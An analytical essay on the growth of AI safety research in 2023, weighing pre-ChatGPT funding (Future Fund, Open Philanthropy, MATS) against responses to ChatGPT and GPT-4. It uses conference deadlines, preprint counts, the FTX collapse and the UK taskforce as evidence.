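Under regranting, the fund gave more than 100 people outside its staff their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and checked their choices mainly for possible harm. The 72 hours start when a regranter recommends a project, so they exclude the time spent finding it. In the open call, about 12% of applications took longer than two weeks, some considerably longer.

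These decisions were fast enough for the money to affect research in 2022. One regrant paid up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer course in machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students. The fund also made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend the summer on research and study, mainly in AI safety.

Papers from the same grants, made between April and June 2022, would have appeared from around the time of ChatGPT's launch through most of the following year. On the illustrative totals worked out earlier, a small grant to a researcher already at work typically leads to a preprint seven months after the decision, which here means November 2022 to January 2023. A preprint from a new hire typically takes 15 months, which means July to September 2023.

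The Future Fund attracted fewer new people than it had hoped. Most of the open-call applications that interested its staff came from people who already worked in its areas or belonged to the effective altruism community, a movement that had supplied much of AI safety's early funding. One exception was Lionel Levine, a Cornell mathematician who received $1.5 million for himself, his students and collaborators to study alignment theory. The fund was more optimistic about regranting, which it thought had reached people it would otherwise have missed, but in June it thought it was too early to judge the results.

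### What the launch could have caused

Research responding to ChatGPT could come from a new grant or from people who already had jobs. Under the illustrative minimums, the fastest new grant takes about three and a half months to produce a preprint, so the first could appear in mid-March 2023, around GPT-4's release. If the grant has to pay for a new hire, that person could start in mid-April and post a preprint in mid-July at the earliest.

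People with jobs don't need a grant, so only the time for research and writing delays their work. The table shows both routes for each kind of output.

| Output | Relevant date | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 papers | Submitted by 28 September 2022 | Cannot be a response |
| MATS fellows, winter 2022–23 | Applied by 24 October 2022 | Cannot be a response |
| ICML 2023 papers | Submitted by 26 January 2023 | Could be either |
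| NeurIPS 2023 papers | Submitted by 17 May 2023 | Could be either |
| Preprints from spring 2023 onwards | Day of posting | Could be either |
| MATS fellows, summer 2023 | Applied by 7 May 2023 | Could be either |
| New hires at nonprofits from mid-April 2023 | Start date | Could be either |
| Forum posts after the launch | Day of posting | Could be either |
| Surge of new LessWrong users, early 2023 | Reported in April 2023 | Probably a response |
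| UK Frontier AI Taskforce | Launched in April 2023 | Probably a response |

The test is whether ChatGPT could have prompted a paper or fellowship, not whether it affected the content. An ICLR author could still have mentioned ChatGPT in the final version of a paper, and a winter MATS fellow could have chosen a project on it after arriving in Berkeley.

ICML papers only just fall outside the first category. The submission deadline came 57 days after ChatGPT's launch, less than the three months assumed as a minimum for research and writing, so no new grant could have led to a paper in time. A team with a half-finished project could have added experiments on ChatGPT or written a quick evaluation of it, but most of the papers must have been under way before the launch. None could have been a response to GPT-4.

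NeurIPS authors had almost six months after ChatGPT's release and nine weeks after GPT-4's. Salaried researchers could complete a short project in that time. A small grant could also produce a paper if the funder and the researcher both worked at close to the fastest speeds, but the typical time from the start of evaluation to a preprint is eight months. Grants prompted by ChatGPT would therefore account for few NeurIPS papers, and a larger share of the response probably came from researchers who changed topic.

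Forum posts need neither money nor review, so there is no minimum delay to help separate the two causes, and the earlier trend is more useful. In 2021 none of LessWrong's main topics accounted for over 30% of posts. Posts about AI began to rise steeply in April 2022 and came to dominate the site that year, while most other topics stayed level. By April 2023 the site's moderators were dealing with many new users who had mainly come to discuss AI. According to *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, this shift had been under way for a few years but had become much more extreme in the past few months. The growth in AI posts therefore began before ChatGPT's release, but the surge of newcomers came mostly after it.

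### Earlier money, new models, or both

The best evidence that the growth of 2023 was mainly a delayed effect of earlier funding is the growth in capacity before the launch. The 23 technical organisations founded in 2021 and 2022 had to recruit and train people before they could publish much, which would put many of their first papers in 2023. The much larger awards for the third MATS cohort also date from this period. In autumn 2023, Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy that most of her grants had gone to groups that did not exist before 2021, or to projects that had become feasible only in the previous couple of years.

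Funding cannot explain all of the growth, though. With the delays in the earlier example, where half of the effect arrived by March 2023, funding would have had to rise almost fourfold on 1 January 2022 for the number of papers to double in 2023. Growth would then have slowed to about 25% in 2024. Known grants did not increase nearly that much, and preprints grew by 146% in 2024. More funding after 2022 could account for part of the later growth, but that part would reflect later decisions.

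The timing of the 2021–2022 expansion doesn't prove that money was its original cause either. AI models had been improving for years. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and in April 2022, as the number of AI posts on LessWrong started to rise, Google announced a larger one, PaLM, and OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2. Funders and researchers could both have been reacting to this progress before ChatGPT came out, so some of the "earlier money" may itself have been a response to capabilities.

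The strongest evidence of a response to ChatGPT and GPT-4 is in the topics researchers studied. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of large language models, found that topics shifted and the number of papers rose sharply in the second quarter of 2023. Before then, most of the topics it tracked had appeared in fewer than 25 papers at ACL, the main conference on language technology, and fewer than 100 on arXiv. Bias and fairness made up a smaller share of the research after mid-2023. The survey attributes the growth partly to the new models, but it shows only that the growth coincided with their release.

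Mainstream researchers changed subject on a far larger scale than safety grants could have paid for. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted five ACL papers on large language models in 2022 and 447 in 2025, half of all those it found since 2017. Very little of that work was about safety, but it shows that a field can turn to a new subject without money earmarked for it, and that most of the papers may come years after the event that prompted the change.

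Acknowledgements also suggest that much of the growth in safety papers came from outside the field's usual funders and organisations. The project that classified conference papers looked for links to a list of known AI safety organisations, programmes and funders. It found links for five of the nine safety papers in 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 it could check in 2026. The count misses some links, and the 2019 sample is tiny. The summary gives no share for 2023, so the comparison shows the direction of the change but not when it happened.

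A combination of the two causes seems more plausible than either alone, with earlier money paying for people and organisations and the new models then changing what they worked on and how much attention they received. For example, Open Philanthropy awarded $5.16 million in November 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, which was founded that year. In May 2023 the center published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading researchers, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In a review of the year, Open Philanthropy counted the statement among the results of its early commitment to AI safety and noted that other grantees had contributed to the UK's AI Safety Summit. A funder has reason to emphasise its own part, but the grants did come first. Without ChatGPT and GPT-4, the statement would probably have received much less attention.

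### Why some people could respond within weeks

A researcher with a salary, a computer and a manager's consent can start on a new topic the next day. University salaries and general grants to organisations usually leave the choice of topic open, although a grant for a named project may not. ChatGPT was also available through a website, so researchers could test a model without first training one.

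Attention moved quickly to large language models in early 2023. In one count of new preprints, the share that mentioned them in the title or abstract rose from under 2% in January to almost 12% in the week of 21 May. Part of that peak came from timing, because authors had just finished the final versions of their ACL papers and many probably posted them then. Some of those papers must have begun before ChatGPT was released, or as work on older models.

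When existing researchers switch to AI safety, the increase in safety papers can also look like growth in the number of researchers. Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers who each publish one paper a year, and two of them work on safety. If four more move to safety after a product launch, the laboratory's safety papers rise from two to six a year, although it has hired nobody and its total output is the same.

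The UK taskforce redirected people quickly and received public money unusually quickly. IBTimes UK's *Britain's AI task force aims to tackle cybersecurity threats* dates its launch, with £100 million, to April 2023. At least its timing and scale were probably a response to ChatGPT, released less than five months earlier, although the published statements don't describe how ministers reached the decision.

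Most of the taskforce's staff had worked on the subject before. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the department's only frontier AI researcher when Ian Hogarth arrived, had paused his doctorate to join in April. On 7 September, Hogarth reported that the team had more than 50 years of combined experience and included people who had worked at Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. All three organisations had received Open Philanthropy grants in 2021 or 2022. By the end of October, the team's combined experience had reached 150 years, according to Hogarth (2023). The taskforce also brought in ARC Evals, which had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. It could recruit so quickly because other organisations had spent years employing and training the people it needed.

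Government funding can also be slow to produce research. In 2022 the UK's research funding agency announced £117 million for doctoral training centres in AI, partly for research on responsible and trustworthy systems. The agency made that decision before ChatGPT was released, but universities had to apply for centres and then admit students, so the students could hardly have contributed to papers published in 2023.

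Companies followed their own budgets and product plans. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team for controlling systems more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. Companies can make such decisions without grants. A 2023 estimate put safety spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture at about $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). If that is roughly right, these companies spent about as much as Cotra's estimate of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, and a study of grants alone would miss that spending.

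### The FTX collapse as a test

If earlier funding drives later output, the loss of a large funder should reduce output after a similar delay. FTX's failure in November 2022 is the closest thing to a test of this, but ChatGPT came out less than three weeks later, which makes the effect of the lost funding harder to isolate.

The effect should have reached people before papers. An organisation waiting for a promised grant would have had to stop hiring at once, and an independent researcher on a one-year grant from mid-2022 would have needed other money by mid-2023. If the delays matched those in the step-change example, half of the drop in papers would have appeared by about January 2024.

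The expected fall in output is smaller than the Future Fund's size suggests, because the fund had existed for less than nine months. At its early pace, it would have given AI projects more than $60 million a year, nearly as much as all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2022, but the field had not yet adjusted to that level of funding. Losing the fund returned grants closer to their 2021 level, so most of the damage would have been growth that never happened, which yearly totals don't show.

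It is also unclear how much money grantees lost. A tally of the fund's database gives about $32 million for AI safety by August 2022. Grantees paid after 11 August, in the three months before the bankruptcy filing, were more likely to have to return the money. The fund's total grantmaking is also uncertain. EA Forum's *Future Fund* puts it at around $100 million over the fund's existence, which is less than the fund had reported by June. The lower figure may be a rough estimate, or may exclude investments and unpaid grants.

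Other funders then replaced some of the money. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply (Stern, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*), and Cotra spent about three months on these cases. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total for all causes rose from about $18 million in 2022 to $42 million in 2023, though its announcements don't separate replacement money from other growth. Funders probably didn't replace all the lost money. Open Philanthropy described a sizable funding gap, and its own available assets had fallen by half, then recovered half of that loss.

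Replacement grants also make the timing of funding misleading. A project that the Future Fund approved in May 2022 could appear in Open Philanthropy's database in January 2023. An analyst could mistake such grants, and ordinary applications delayed while Cotra handled the emergency, for a response to the launch of ChatGPT.

The yearly counts of papers rose in both 2023 and 2024. The number of new technical organisations fell from 14 in 2022 to ten in 2023, as one would expect after the loss of a funder that liked to support new projects, but with numbers this small the change could easily be chance. Discussion fell more clearly: *EA EDA*, an analysis of activity on the EA Forum, found that comments dropped quickly after FTX and several other controversies, and settled around May 2023. AI safety nevertheless became the most frequent topic there from March onward, according to a summary of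 *EA EDA*. People had many reasons to leave the forum, so the drop in comments is weak evidence about funding.

The absence of a fall therefore doesn't show that funding had no effect, because replacement grants, the fund's short life and the new interest in AI could each have masked an effect. But it is evidence against the idea that the field's output in 2023 and 2024 closely followed philanthropic grants alone.

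### Who should have grown, and when

The three explanations imply different patterns, some of which the existing records can check.

| Main cause of the growth in 2023 | Expected pattern | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier money | Grantees from 2021–2022 grow first; growth slows in 2024 | New technical organisations fit; the faster growth of papers in 2024 does not |
| New models | People without safety grants enter the field; most growth comes after spring 2023 | Topics, new forum users and the growth of 2024 fit; the founding of technical groups in 2021–2022 does not |
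| Earlier money for capacity, then redirection by new models | Existing teams change topic first; newcomers follow | The taskforce's recruits and the speed of topic changes fit; nobody has measured changes for individual researchers |

The third pattern fits best, but almost any mixture of old and new researchers would fit it. A stricter test would check what the people who wrote safety papers in 2023 had published before. If most had already published on safety, the growth came from existing safety researchers. If most had published on other parts of machine learning, it came from researchers who changed subject. If most had never published, training programmes and new students would have contributed more. The published counts give totals without this breakdown.

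### A verdict for each kind of output

More of the conference papers from 2023 came from decisions made before ChatGPT's launch than their dates suggest. ICLR accounted for about a quarter of that year's accepted papers at the three conferences. If its share of safety papers was similar to the others', about 24 of the 101 safety papers could not have been a response to ChatGPT. Most of the ICML papers also came from decisions made before the launch. Only at NeurIPS could many papers have begun after it. The big increase in safety papers came in 2024, the first year when every submission deadline fell at least nine months after the launch.

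Roughly 60% of the 890 preprints in 2023 fit the earlier growth trend, but that trend accounts for only 20–30% of the increase of 463 from 2022. If growth had continued at its 2022 rate of 22%, there would have been about 520 preprints in 2023. At ETO's longer-term rate of 33%, there would have been about 570. New models probably account for more of the remaining increase than delayed grants do, given what happened in 2024. Some of it may also come from researchers who started to use the phrase "AI safety" for work they were already doing.

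The winter MATS training cohort resulted from earlier decisions. Some applicants to the summer cohort may have been responding to ChatGPT or GPT-4, but the programme they applied to was the result of funding in 2021 and 2022. The new models probably affected the number and interests of applicants more than the number of places.

Many nonprofit hires in the first months of 2023 must have come from budgets and searches that predated ChatGPT. By the end of the year, nonprofit hires could have come from either earlier plans or a response to ChatGPT. The UK taskforce's posts were probably a response to ChatGPT, although earlier grants had helped pay for the experience of the people hired. Too few companies publish hiring dates to tell what prompted their hires.

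Founding dates suggest that most technical organisations had earlier causes, while many of the policy and advocacy groups that followed were a response to later events. Headcount growth fits this pattern, since about 400 of the 700 FTE that the field appears to have added between 2022 and 2025 were in non-technical work, where most of the new organisations date from 2023 or later. How many of those people had started by the end of 2023 is unknown.
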